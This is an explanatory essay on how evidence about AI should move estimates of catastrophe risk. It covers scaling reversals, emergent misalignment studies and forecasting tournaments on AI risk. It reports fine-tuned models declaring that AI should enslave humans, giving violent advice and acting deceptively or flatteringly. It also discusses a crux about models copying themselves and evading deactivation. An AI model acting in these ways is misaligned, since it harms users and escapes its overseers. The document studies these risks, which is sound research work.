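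A trend that appears in small models may reverse in larger ones. *Inverse Scaling Can Become U-Shaped*, by Jason Wei and colleagues, revisited eleven tasks on which larger models had done worse than smaller ones. When models of up to 540 billion parameters were included, performance recovered on six tasks and kept getting worse on four. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wu and Lo, 2024) found similar reversals within ordinary tests. As models grew, their answers to hard questions got worse and then better, while their answers to easy ones improved, declined and improved again. For a while the two trends cancelled out and the total score stayed flat. The score rose sharply once answers to the easy questions began to improve again. A flat total score can therefore hide large changes, including declines on some questions.

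Other failures increase steadily over the sizes tested. *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026) describes models that learn repeatedly from their own outputs, with a fixed cue such as the word "Excellent" as extra information. In Alibaba's Qwen3 family, the effect on misbehaviour in response to harmful requests rose with each step in size, from a slight decrease at 0.6 billion parameters to the largest increase at 32 billion. Part of this trend arises because the smaller models already complied with more harmful requests and had less room to get worse. The paper also attributes it to larger models' greater ability to learn from the text they are given.

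### Emergent misalignment

The best-studied recent failure is *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow task makes it misbehave across many unrelated ones. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with code that contained undisclosed security flaws. The model learned to write insecure code, but it also sometimes declared that AI should enslave humans, or gave violent advice, when asked ordinary questions unrelated to programming. It did so in about 20% of its answers to eight selected questions, while the original GPT-4o never did.

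Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did fine-tuning on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a class. Betley and colleagues therefore suspect that the model learns the apparent intention behind the answers as well as their content. The 20% rate depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was only 6% on 48 questions that the original researchers had registered in advance.

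The effect was close to absent in OpenAI's weaker models and reached about 50% in the newer GPT-4.1. But other researchers soon produced it in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters by fine-tuning them on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Betley and colleagues report that these datasets led to misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and that the rate rose with size in two of the three model families. They also found that some models that had seemed unaffected began to misbehave when asked to answer in the form of Python code, which was closer to the fine-tuning examples.

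#### How the effect depends on size

Schreiber and Goldstein compared the widest range of model sizes. They fine-tuned two versions of each of twelve open models, one on secure code and one on insecure code. The largest model had 671 billion parameters. Each version completed 240 neutral sentences, and another model rated the completions for alignment from 0 to 10. Only two models scored reliably lower after training on insecure code. Qwen3-235B lost about one point, and DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest, lost three to four. Three others scored lower in only one of two training runs, as one would expect if the results depend partly on chance in training.

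The correlation between model size and effect was 0.67 with GPT-4o included. It depends mainly on the few models with more than about 200 billion parameters, and GPT-4o's size is an outside estimate. When trained on bad medical advice, all twelve open models got worse, and the correlation was 0.90. Medical advice is closer to the harms that the sentences were used to measure, so some of this effect may be the models doing what they had learned rather than generalising in a surprising way.

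In a later and more detailed study, *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) found no such pattern. They fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, flattery and hostility to humans. They excluded test questions from the same field as the fine-tuning data. They calculated each score by dividing the increase in how often a model misbehaved by the largest increase possible. A model that misbehaved 20% of the time before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards would score 0.5, because its rate rose by 40 percentage points out of a possible 80.

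| Model | Parameters (billions) | Average deterioration |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 4 | 0.217 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 | 0.236 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 12 | 0.220 |
| Ministral-3-14B | 14 | 0.565 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 | 0.001 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 31 | 0.079 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 | 0.197 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 70 | 0.306 |

The correlation between the last two columns is about −0.06. The largest model here has 70 billion parameters, so this does not contradict a threshold near 200 billion. It does count against a steady increase up to 70 billion, especially as the two Gemma 3 models are practically tied and the larger Qwen3 model did slightly better than the smaller one. The two newest models deteriorated least, so changes in how companies build and train models may matter more than size over this range.

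The worst model in the table, Ministral-3-14B, also lost nearly seven percentage points on tests of general ability, so some of its bad answers may be due to reduced ability. The near-zero result for Qwen3.8-27B may come from the fine-tuning method, which changed the attention mechanism in only 16 of the model's 64 layers, so it doesn't show that the model is immune. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so their results don't show how much would change with another run.

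They also found that a single score can miss a failure completely. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the eight models averaged a rate of zero on the eight questions from the original research, but they gave discriminatory answers clearly more often. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on those questions, 68% differed by more than 0.2 on at least one behaviour.

#### Remedies

A failure that is easy to fix should raise a reader's estimate of AI risk by less. Evidence from small models is even less reliable on how easy the fix is. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models usually learned to write insecure code before they became broadly misaligned. In five of seven cases, stopping the training early avoided the problem and kept at least 90% of what the model had learned. This never worked with medical advice. Betley and colleagues had earlier reached a more pessimistic view,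 because the 32-billion-parameter model they followed through training was still improving at the coding task after misalignment had begun.

Brief training on good examples also appeared to correct misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice and then on safe advice. Its misaligned answers dropped sharply after only 40 safe examples, and training it on risky advice again did not bring them back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared and they could misalign the model a second time. A reader who had lowered their estimate of AI risk because of the first result would have been responding mostly to the difference in answer length.

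### Which results have carried over

Findings about loss have carried over to larger models most reliably, provided that researchers tune the small models thoroughly and do not extrapolate much beyond a factor of ten. Comparisons between designs can carry over too. Lourie and colleagues used models of 4 to 134 million parameters to test where to place a component that stabilises training, a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle. They reached the answer that developers of large models had already adopted. However, they knew that answer beforehand, and one of their two extrapolation methods would have made the other design look better at sizes they had not tested.

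Whether a failure occurs at all also seems to depend little on model size. Emergent misalignment occurs in several model families, in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters and in one with 671 billion. But this is weaker evidence for relying on small experiments than it appears, because researchers first saw the effect in GPT-4o and then worked out how to produce it in small models. Experiments on small models have since shown that the failure is not limited to one company or one training method, which helps in judging whether future systems might have it.

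The size of an effect has not carried over from one model to the next. The rate of misaligned answers varies with the model, the fine-tuning data, the questions and the answer format, often by more than it varies with scale. A reader who sees a rate of 20% in one model therefore has little basis for predicting the rate in the next. Similarly, when a task is scored all-or-nothing, a small model's zero is compatible with almost any score from a larger model.

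Null results have held up worst, and greater scale is only one reason. Success on Word in Context required a larger model. But a longer test showed that GPT-3's small versions could already do some arithmetic, and a change of answer format revealed misalignment in models that had seemed free of it. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, insecure code did not reliably misalign any of the nine models below 200 billion parameters, but bad medical advice misaligned all nine. So a small model that passes one test may already have a failure that a different test would reveal.

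## What researchers say a result would do to their estimate

When a result depends this much on the model, the test and the scoring, a reader can nearly always find a reason afterwards to give it more or less weight. That is harder for someone who has made a *conditional forecast*, which states in advance the credence they would hold if a given event occurred. For example, someone who puts AI risk at 5% might say they would move to 8% if a certain model sabotaged its safety tests, and to 4% if it did not. Anyone can then compare the forecast with the person's actual estimate after the result.

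The estimates also have to be consistent with each other, and Carlsmith's at first were not. Today's estimate should equal the average of the two possible later estimates, weighted by the probability of each result, so this reader has implicitly given the sabotage a 25% chance.

### How much a question is worth

A *crux* is a question whose answer would change a person's credence on the main claim. The Forecasting Research Institute ranks possible cruxes by their *value of information* (VOI), which Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, describe as the amount a person expects to learn from the answer. If U is an AI catastrophe and c is the event that the question asks about, then

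VOI = P(c) × KL[P(U | c) ‖ P(U)] + P(not c) × KL[P(U | not c) ‖ P(U)]

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability is from another. For a new credence p and an old credence q,

KL[p ‖ q] = p × log(p/q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

This is zero when p equals q and grows as they move apart. With base-10 logarithms, the formula reproduces the institute's published figures. The institute also divides each VOI by the value of knowing for certain whether the catastrophe will happen, since that is the most anyone can learn. The result is the share of a person's uncertainty that they expect the answer to the question to remove.

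The first column below comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *adversarial-collab*, a data package from a project that brought together people with opposing views on AI risk. A participant with the alias Eve considered whether AI would play a part in most of the costliest cyberattacks before 2030 and whether a security breach would kill or injure at least 100 people. The other two columns are illustrations by Rosenberg and colleagues.

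| | Eve | Worried person | Sceptic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in catastrophe now | 3% | 25% | 1% |
| Chance that the event happens | 15% | 20% | 20% |
| Credence if it happens | 3% | 6.2% | 3.37% |
| Credence if it does not | 3% | 29.7% | 0.41% |
| VOI | 0 | 0.0127 | 0.0023 |
| Share of the maximum | 0% | 5.2% | 9.5% |

Eve's estimate would stay at 3% whatever happened, so both divergences are zero and the question is no use to her as a guide to AI risk, however serious the attacks would be. For the worried person, the divergence is 0.0536 if the event happens and 0.0025 if it does not. Weighting these by 20% and 80% gives an average of 0.0127, out of a possible 0.244.

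VOI depends partly on how likely a person thinks the event is. If the worried person would jump to 90% after some dreadful event but gave that event one chance in a thousand, learning whether it happened would remove only about 0.2% of their uncertainty. VOI is therefore useful for judging which experiments are worth waiting for, but it poorly predicts how a person would react to a shock.

The two illustrations are about as informative as the best question that the typical participant in each camp found among several dozen, most of them about events before 2030. So after weeks of work on the subject, at least half of each camp expected the answer to even their best question to remove no more than about a tenth of their uncertainty, though others expected more. A single technical paper would normally remove less than a tenth.

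One question asked whether, by 2030, there would be at least four peer-reviewed examples of AI models in different fields independently showing instrumental convergence. The answer had a value of information (VOI) of zero for the median person in both camps. One participant thought such examples would not be very difficult to produce. Another had already reviewed a paper that claimed to have one and expected more to follow. Participants spent no more than ten minutes on each of these questions, and Rosenberg and colleagues suspect the wording was at fault, since both camps considered instrumental convergence important. But the comments also fit the rule that a consistent reader's estimate should hardly change after a result they already expected.

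People can find more informative questions if they look for them deliberately. In interviews for *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), 24 people, most of them experts on AI or existential risk, named events that would greatly change their estimates of extinction risk. Eight skilled forecasters then compared a selection of the resulting questions with the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Among questions about events before 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones. The most informative question overall, about whether AI would cause large numbers of deaths without an effective response, removed 6.3% of the forecasters' uncertainty, compared with 0.3% for the most informative popular question, about progress in aligning very capable AI.

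### If AI could do a month of research

METR is an organisation that tests what AI systems can do on their own. In 2025 it worked with the Forecasting Research Institute to ask eight people with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI progress, and ten superforecasters, how several hypothetical results like its own would change their forecasts.

The forecast was about *effective compute*, a measure that combines the computation used in training with improvements in method. If a developer uses twice the computation and its methods need half as much for the same performance, effective compute has grown fourfold. METR asked for the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by as large a factor as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. That would mean AI was progressing three times as fast as it had in those six years.

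The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. METR then asked them to suppose that tests had shown AI systems doing better than human researchers on open-ended projects that take a month. The medians became 20.5% and 18%. A consistent person would move from 8% to 18% after seeing evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 2.5. The experts' median hardly changed, and the gap between the groups shrank from 12 points to 2.5.

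METR also asked participants to suppose that AI systems had exceeded human performance on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take about a day. This made little difference to either group's estimates. Many participants already expected it to happen by 2027, and one pointed out that developers might train their systems to do well on the benchmark, even unintentionally, without the skill carrying over to other work. A third hypothetical finding was that a panel of experts agreed AI could replace human researchers. The expert participants thought this would make a threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more doubtful.

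METR also asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of the world's energy consumption within a year and a disaster on the scale of COVID-19. The experts' median was above 18% for every event, and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave much higher probabilities when they assumed that AI progress had sped up threefold or tenfold, but their relative increases were similar, which hardly narrows so wide a gap. If both groups doubled their estimates, an expert at 18% would reach 36%, while a superforecaster at 0.5% would reach 1%.

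The hypothetical result settled most of the disagreement between the experts and the superforecasters about whether AI progress would speed up, but little of their disagreement about whether the speed-up would be dangerous. The medians could easily have been different, because each comes from ten people or fewer, and on several questions the participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude. Their written reasons also suggest that they interpreted the speed-up differently. The experts generally took a threefold acceleration to mean that AI with general, human-level abilities had arrived, whereas the superforecasters were split on this.

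### Catastrophe under slow and rapid progress

A larger group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, has since answered a similar question directly about catastrophe. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, its experts estimated the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe that killed over a tenth of humanity within five years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives their median estimates for a slow scenario, in which AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

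| Catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the last row, the panelists estimated how likely a catastrophe would be if they knew that AI progress had been slow or rapid. They did not estimate what would happen if someone sped AI up and left everything else alone, and nobody has observed either scenario. The difference of eight percentage points is therefore a correlation in the forecasters' beliefs, and it does not show that rapid progress makes a catastrophe five times as likely.

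Some of the eight-point difference probably reflects a belief that faster progress itself raises the risk. Optimists and pessimists on the panel agreed that it does, because it leaves society less time to adapt. But a world with rapid progress may also be one in which companies raced each other and governments did little, and these could be dangerous in their own right. A law that slowed AI down might therefore reduce the risk by more or by less than eight points, depending on what else it changed.

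Conversely, a consistent panelist who learned only that the catastrophe had happened would have to multiply their odds of rapid rather than slow progress by five, even though the catastrophe would not have caused the progress. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, one worried participant said that a year of 15% growth in the world economy would lower their estimate of AI risk, because such growth would mean that very advanced AI already existed and that humanity had survived a year of it.

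A correlation is enough for someone who only wants to know how to respond to news. Suppose a reader accepts the panel's figures for 2100, ignores the moderate scenario and gives rapid progress a 20% chance. Their overall estimate is 3.6%. If they read a paper on AI's abilities and raise that chance to 40%, their estimate should rise to 5.2%, as long as they learn nothing else about the risk from the paper. A paper that showed both rapid progress and a reliable method of control would need a different calculation.

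Readers will be able to check only one of the two columns, because progress by 2030 will not be both slow and rapid. The panel also made other forecasts that can at least be scored soon. Its experts expected Americans to report $46 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2031 after slow progress, and $70 billion after rapid progress. If progress is rapid and losses come to $70 billion, that will support the second forecast, but it won't show what the losses would have been if progress had been slow.

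### A condition that AI had already met

Researchers can check whether people change their estimates as they said they would only if the stated condition comes true. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, which the Forecasting Research Institute published in July 2025, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. The experts' median was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% on the condition, met almost immediately, that AI could match the best of several teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks how to solve problems in virology experiments.

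Most participants did not expect AI to match a top-performing team until after 2030. But in April 2025, within months of the survey, the institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, tested OpenAI's o3 model and found that it already did. AI had probably also achieved another capability in the study, strong performance on long written questions about biological threats.

By the 1/x bound, experts who held both median estimates could have given the capability at most a 20% chance, which fits their belief that it was years away. After learning about o3, they should have raised their risk estimate to 1.5%, unless they also learned something else that mattered.

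Nobody appears to have published a follow-up with new estimates from the 46 experts, but a later survey by the same institute gives a rough indication. In or after August 2025, when the o3 result was public, the institute asked 77 people for the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%, even though this definition is slightly broader than the first and should, if anything, have led to higher answers.

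This does not show that anyone failed to change their estimate as they had said they would. The second group included more superforecasters, some of its members may not have heard about o3, and those who had may not have considered the virology test important. But if experts in general had moved from 0.3% to 1.5%, the second group's estimates would probably show some sign of it.

### A follow-up after a laboratory trial

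*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, seems to be the closest existing comparison between how people say a result would change their estimates and how their estimates actually change. Its 77 participants (30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists) predicted the results of a trial by Active Site, a nonprofit, and said how different results would affect their estimates of the risk of an outbreak. Three months later, 65 of them learned the results and gave new estimates.

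The trial tested whether language models help beginners with laboratory work. Active Site randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and several language models, some with their biological safeguards removed. The novices spent eight weeks trying, with minimal instructions, to grow human cells, assemble pieces of DNA and produce a harmless type of virus. In the end, 5.2% of those with language models completed all three tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a difference that chance could easily explain. The median forecaster had predicted 27% with language models and 12% without.

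The models had helped much less than people expected, so the forecasters had reason to lower their estimates of the risk. Twenty-six of the 65 forecasters lowered theirs, 30 made no change and nine raised theirs. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Parry and colleagues write that most forecasters revised their estimates down slightly, but by their own count 40% did.

After the real result, the forecasters' median estimate of the risk was close to the one they had given for a similar hypothetical result. When they considered hypothetical results, their median was 0.3% if 5% of novices succeeded and 1.3% if 50% did. After a real result of about 5%, it was 0.2%. But some of the hypothetical questions were about a repeat of the trial with newer models, and the medians can be similar even if individuals' new estimates differ greatly from what they had said. Parry and colleagues' summary reports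 how many people moved in each direction, but doesn't compare each person's new estimate with the one they had stated for that result.

There is also reason to doubt that the trial caused the whole change. The 15 forecasters who had predicted the results most accurately should have learned the least from them. Yet six of the 15 lowered their estimates, the same 40% as in the whole group, and their median fell from 0.18% to 0.10%. By the second survey the participants had also seen each other's forecasts, which may be why their estimates were closer together. Three months of new models and other news may also have influenced them. Nobody asked a separate group for new estimates without telling them the results, so the survey can't separate these influences.

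After learning the results, the forecasters still thought the trial measured something important. Their median estimate would rise from 0.3% to 0.7% if a repeat found that 25% of novices succeeded with language models and 5% without them. But they expected only 7% to succeed with language models in 2026, and 11% in 2030.

### Why people may not move as they said

A conditional forecast describes what a person would believe if they learned one thing, but people learn of a real result along with its details and other news. An expert who imagined AI matching virologists in the 2030s may have pictured systems that could also guide a beginner through an experiment. o3 passed the written test in 2025, but it was unclear whether it could also do this. The Active Site trial, which used models available that summer, suggested that such help was still limited. An expert who knew about both results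 could reasonably have kept their estimate well below 1.5%.

Safeguards could have a similar effect. In the biological-risk study, the experts' median estimate was 1.25% if AI enabled half of all non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also kept their models' weights private and made their safeguards harder to evade, and major economies required makers of synthetic DNA and RNA to screen customers and orders. Someone who learns that AI has become more capable and that these precautions are in place is therefore in a different situation from the one in the original question.

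A less respectable reason for a mismatch is that a person may accept a test as decisive while its result is hypothetical, then find faults in it when the result is unwelcome. McDiarmid expected the psychologists in his replication study to do this and so to change their beliefs less than they had said they would, but they changed them slightly more. This is some evidence that people state their updates honestly, at least when the later question is the same as the earlier one and they have no strong stake in the answer.

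McDiarmid's method could be copied almost exactly for a paper on AI. A real result may fall between the hypothetical ones, so he estimated each psychologist's prediction for it by drawing a straight line between their answers for the two nearest hypothetical results. He also had a control group that made no predictions, because predicting might change how people update. Someone who has said they would move their estimate to 10% may feel obliged to do so.

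A study of this kind could explain why an AI researcher did not change their estimate after reading a paper. If they had given the result a 95% chance, they had already taken most of it into account. If they had said, like Eve, that the answer would make no difference, they never thought it was relevant to catastrophe. If they had called the result unlikely and said it would double their estimate, something else must have happened, and the people running the study could ask them what. Comparing only the estimates from before and after reading would not distinguish these cases.

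McCaslin and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether forecasters update as they expected to. They hope to check this in 2030, when the first of their questions resolve. The Forecasting Research Institute already has a suitable panel for such a check. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that 264 members of the institute's panel answered a question about AI's effect on society for a second time after nine months.

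## What weeks of debate did to risk estimates

The Forecasting Research Institute has put people with opposing estimates of AI risk in contact for weeks, so that each side could hear the other's best arguments and question the people who held them. Their estimates changed very little, although one might expect weeks of debate to change them more than a technical paper would, since hardly anyone studies a paper for that long.

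### The 2022 tournament

The Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, with 169 participants, 59 questions and four stages. Participants began by forecasting alone. The organisers then put superforecasters and experts in separate online groups. Later they merged each group of superforecasters with a group of experts, who debated the questions again and submitted new individual forecasts. According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, there were rewards for accuracy and for written reasoning that improved other people's forecasts. People typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

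Karger and colleagues report that four months of discussion did not materially change the views of either the superforecasters or the experts. The superforecasters' median estimate for extinction caused by AI was still 0.38%, compared with the experts' 3%. The two groups often agreed about AI in the short term. The experts were also more worried about other dangers. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, they gave a 6% chance of human extinction by 2100 from any cause, while the superforecasters gave 1%. Some of the disagreement was therefore about how fragile humanity is, a question that papers on AI could not settle.

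Critics doubted that the tournament had given participants a fair chance to persuade each other. The writer Scott Alexander suggested that many participants had barely encountered the arguments about AI extinction before, and that a couple of months spent partly on other questions was too short to absorb them. Peter McCluskey, a participant who was worried about AI, admitted that he had been unprepared to explain why it was more than hype. Others recalled that the superforecasters and experts met only after months of work, when enthusiasm was fading, and that comment threads were a poor place to explore a disagreement. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

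### Eight weeks with an opponent

The institute designed its next project partly to answer these criticisms. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues organised an *adversarial collaboration* on AI risk, a format in which opponents try to state each other's views fairly and agree beforehand on what evidence should change each side's views. The 11 "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament who had put the risk of extinction from AI below 1% and explained their reasoning well. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and well-informed generalists whom the organisers expected to put the risk above 10%. Staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the project, recommended some of them.

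Before the debate, the organisers asked the sceptics to read a series of essays by Holden Karnofsky on why AI could make this century decisive. The two groups then argued on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant also had a video call with someone from the other side, where they summarised each other's views and looked for the points their disagreement depended on. Most sceptics attended question-and-answer sessions with outside experts on AI risk. The median sceptic worked on the project for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

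The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse in which, for at least a million years, the population stayed below one million or the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year.

| | Median before | Median after | Mean before | Mean after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% | 0.0001% to 2% |
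| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% | 2.4% to 55% |

The difference between the medians fell from about 25 percentage points to 20, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. In terms of odds, the concerned median was 333 times the sceptical one at the start and 208 times at the end. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. Their median rose slightly, while their mean fell.

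Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them, but not all of this was due to the debate. GPT-4 had come out just before the project began, and governments and the public were starting to respond. Three of the six gave that response as their reason. One of them, who went from 60% to 30%, cited a change in public opinion that made a slowdown in AI research more likely. Of the other three, one had a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arrived, one had shifted some probability from extinction to an AI takeover that people survive, and one gave no reason. The study had no comparison group of similar people who didn't take part in the debate, so it can't show how far estimates would have fallen anyway.

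Participants in other adversarial collaborations report more change, though they rarely change sides. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration* (2026) surveyed and interviewed 29 scholars who had completed 13 such projects. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had changed, 24% reported no change and 41% said it was complicated. One scholar had learned when a collaborator's intuition held and when their own did. These projects typically ran new studies, so participants had new results to learn from. The sample also excluded scholars whose collaborations had collapsed.

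### The question that would narrow the gap most

The 2023 participants and organisers came up with about 250 possible cruxes. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of 33 cruxes and about an hour on each of four. To find questions whose answers would bring two people's views closer, Rosenberg and colleagues used the *value of discrimination*, a measure related to the value of information. It is the expected reduction in the pair's disagreement once the answer is known.

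They measured disagreement with the same divergence as before, now taken in both directions. For two credences a and b, the sum of the two divergences simplifies to

disagreement = (a − b) × ln(odds of a / odds of b)

The best question was whether METR, or a similar group, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. The pair with the median result were Blake, a sceptic, and Yael, a concerned participant (both names are aliases).

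| | Blake | Yael | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credence in catastrophe now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 1.135 |
| If METR reports these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 1.603 |
| If it does not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 0.923 |
| Chance that METR reports them | 15% | 31.5% | |

Rosenberg and colleagues combined the two chances in the last row by taking the geometric mean of the odds, which gives 22.17%. Weighting the two possible disagreements accordingly gives an average of 1.074, about 5.3% less than now. (Their published figure, 5.35%, differs because of rounding.) The expected gap between Blake and Yael shrinks from 22.7 to about 21.7 percentage points.

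If METR found dangerous abilities, Blake and Yael would both raise their estimates, and the gap between them would widen to about 30 percentage points. They would move closer only if METR found nothing, because Yael would then become less worried. The median sceptic would react much more strongly than Blake to a finding of dangerous abilities, raising their risk estimate from 0.1% to 1%, but gave such a finding only a 1% chance.

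Even the small expected convergence depends on how one combines the two forecasts. By Yael's own figures, her estimate should stay at 22.9% on average, as it must for a consistent reader. It falls in the calculation only because the combined chance of a positive finding, 22%, is lower than the 31.5% she gave. On average, the question will narrow the gap by about 1.8 percentage points if Blake's 15% is right, and not at all if Yael's 31.5% is right. The question would therefore bring them together mainly by showing whose short-term expectations were better.

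This was still the best question for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a concerned participant, counting its quick and detailed versions together. The next best question, about AI that creates and deploys new AI software, was best for seven. For the median pair, a war between major powers would close an expected 2.1% of the disagreement. If the computation that some major field of AI needs for its best performance fell a hundredfold within a month, that would close an expected 1.4%. Readers can't add these percentages, since the events are related and nobody asked the participants what they would believe if several happened.

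### Evidence that would drive the groups apart

Some questions would increase disagreement. The worst was whether, by 2030, at least three of five named alignment researchers (who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend) would say they had halved their estimates of AI risk. Riley, a concerned participant who put the risk at 30%, would lower that estimate to 15% if they did and raise it to about 34% if they did not. Claire, a sceptic who put it at 0.0000001%, would keep the same estimate either way. Both expected the researchers to keep their views, so Riley would most likely become more worried. The expected increase in disagreement between Riley and Claire was about 10%.

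Seven of the nine sceptics who answered this question would ignore the researchers' change of mind. One of them, Gus, reasoned that people whose arguments had not yet convinced him thought too differently from him for their change of mind to matter much, unless he learned the reason for it. Each group's most informative question before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. For the sceptics, the question was whether the median superforecaster from the tournament would reach a risk estimate of 5%. Rosenberg and colleagues think peers matter mainly because a trusted person's change of mind signals surprising new information. An opponent's change of mind could signal the same thing, but the sceptics mostly gave it no weight.

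Even people on the same side disagreed about whether other evidence would raise or lower their estimates. If the world economy grew by more than 15% in some year before 2070, ten of the 22 participants would become more worried about AI, eight would become less worried and four would not change their estimates. Some of the concerned group would take METR's hypothetical finding as a sign that dangerous systems were coming sooner, while others would be reassured that testers could catch the problem by 2030.

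### Did the two sides understand each other?

More reading and discussion should help if the participants failed to converge because they had misunderstood each other. Rosenberg and colleagues tested for misunderstanding by asking everyone at the end for the three best arguments on each side. The concerned participants correctly reported that sceptics think extinction would require many things to go wrong, that killing everybody is hard and that the case for worry is mostly theoretical. The sceptics correctly reported that concerned people think progress is fast, alignment is hard and developers have reasons to be careless.

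A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary noticed that the sceptics' account of the concerned side omits one concerned participant's argument that *avoiding* extinction requires many things to go right, some of them unlikely. This argument reverses the sceptics' favourite one, so they may have missed something important. Some participants also complained that the other group had misunderstood them. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that summarising an argument may not require the deepest understanding of it.

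After weeks of discussing the arguments, the sceptics and the concerned participants still gave odds that differed 200-fold, so ignorance of the arguments can't explain much of their disagreement. The sceptics also spent more than twice as long on the project as the concerned participants, and the typical sceptic's estimate barely changed.

### How fast the world changes

The sceptics generally assumed that the world changes slowly. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 90% among the sceptics and 88% in the concerned group. But the sceptics expected a long delay between that point and any loss of human control. Their median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2450, compared with 2045 in the concerned group.

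Sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need people and that robots would lag behind software. They also gave a 20% chance that people would develop such AI by 2100 but not deploy it widely, compared with 4% in the concerned group. The concerned participants thought the arrival of a more intelligent species was dangerous enough by itself, because many large mammals died out when humans spread across the continents.

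The two groups gave much more similar risk estimates for the next thousand years. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, the loss of half the population and a collapse in average well-being.

| When a bad outcome happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
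| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

These are medians for each row, so the columns don't add up to 100%. They suggest that the sceptics were expecting much of the danger later more than dismissing it. Many of them found even their low estimates worrying, and Gus called a 1% risk high.

Timing doesn't explain all of the disagreement, however. The groups' estimates of a bad outcome before 2100 differed by a factor of about five, but their estimates that an AI would *intentionally* cause extinction by then differed by a factor of 600, at 12% for the concerned group and 0.02% for the sceptics. They also disagreed about catastrophes that some people might survive. The concerned median for AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years was 32%, and the sceptical median was 1%.

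The Forecasting Research Institute's newer expert panel also suggests that the speed of AI progress affects risk estimates, but not enough to explain a gap this large. The panel's median expert attributes 67% of all global catastrophic risk to AI if progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow. The same experts thought a catastrophe by 2100 about five times as likely after rapid progress as after slow progress. Even if every concerned participant expected rapid progress and every sceptic expected slow progress, a factor of five would explain only a small part of their disagreement.

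### Trust in long arguments

The case for AI catastrophe usually has several steps, such as people building very capable AI, the AI acquiring dangerous goals, and nobody stopping it in time. Sceptics doubted that such chains of reasoning were useful for forecasting, while concerned participants gave them more weight.

Differences at each step of an argument can compound into a much larger difference in the final estimate. Suppose the argument has six steps, all of which must hold for a catastrophe to occur. A person who gives each step a 79% chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, ends up near the concerned group's 25%. One who gives each step 32% ends up near the sceptics' 0.1%. If a paper then proved one of the steps, the first person would go to about 32% and the second to about 0.3%. The sceptic's estimate would triple, but the two estimates would still differ by a factor of about a hundred.

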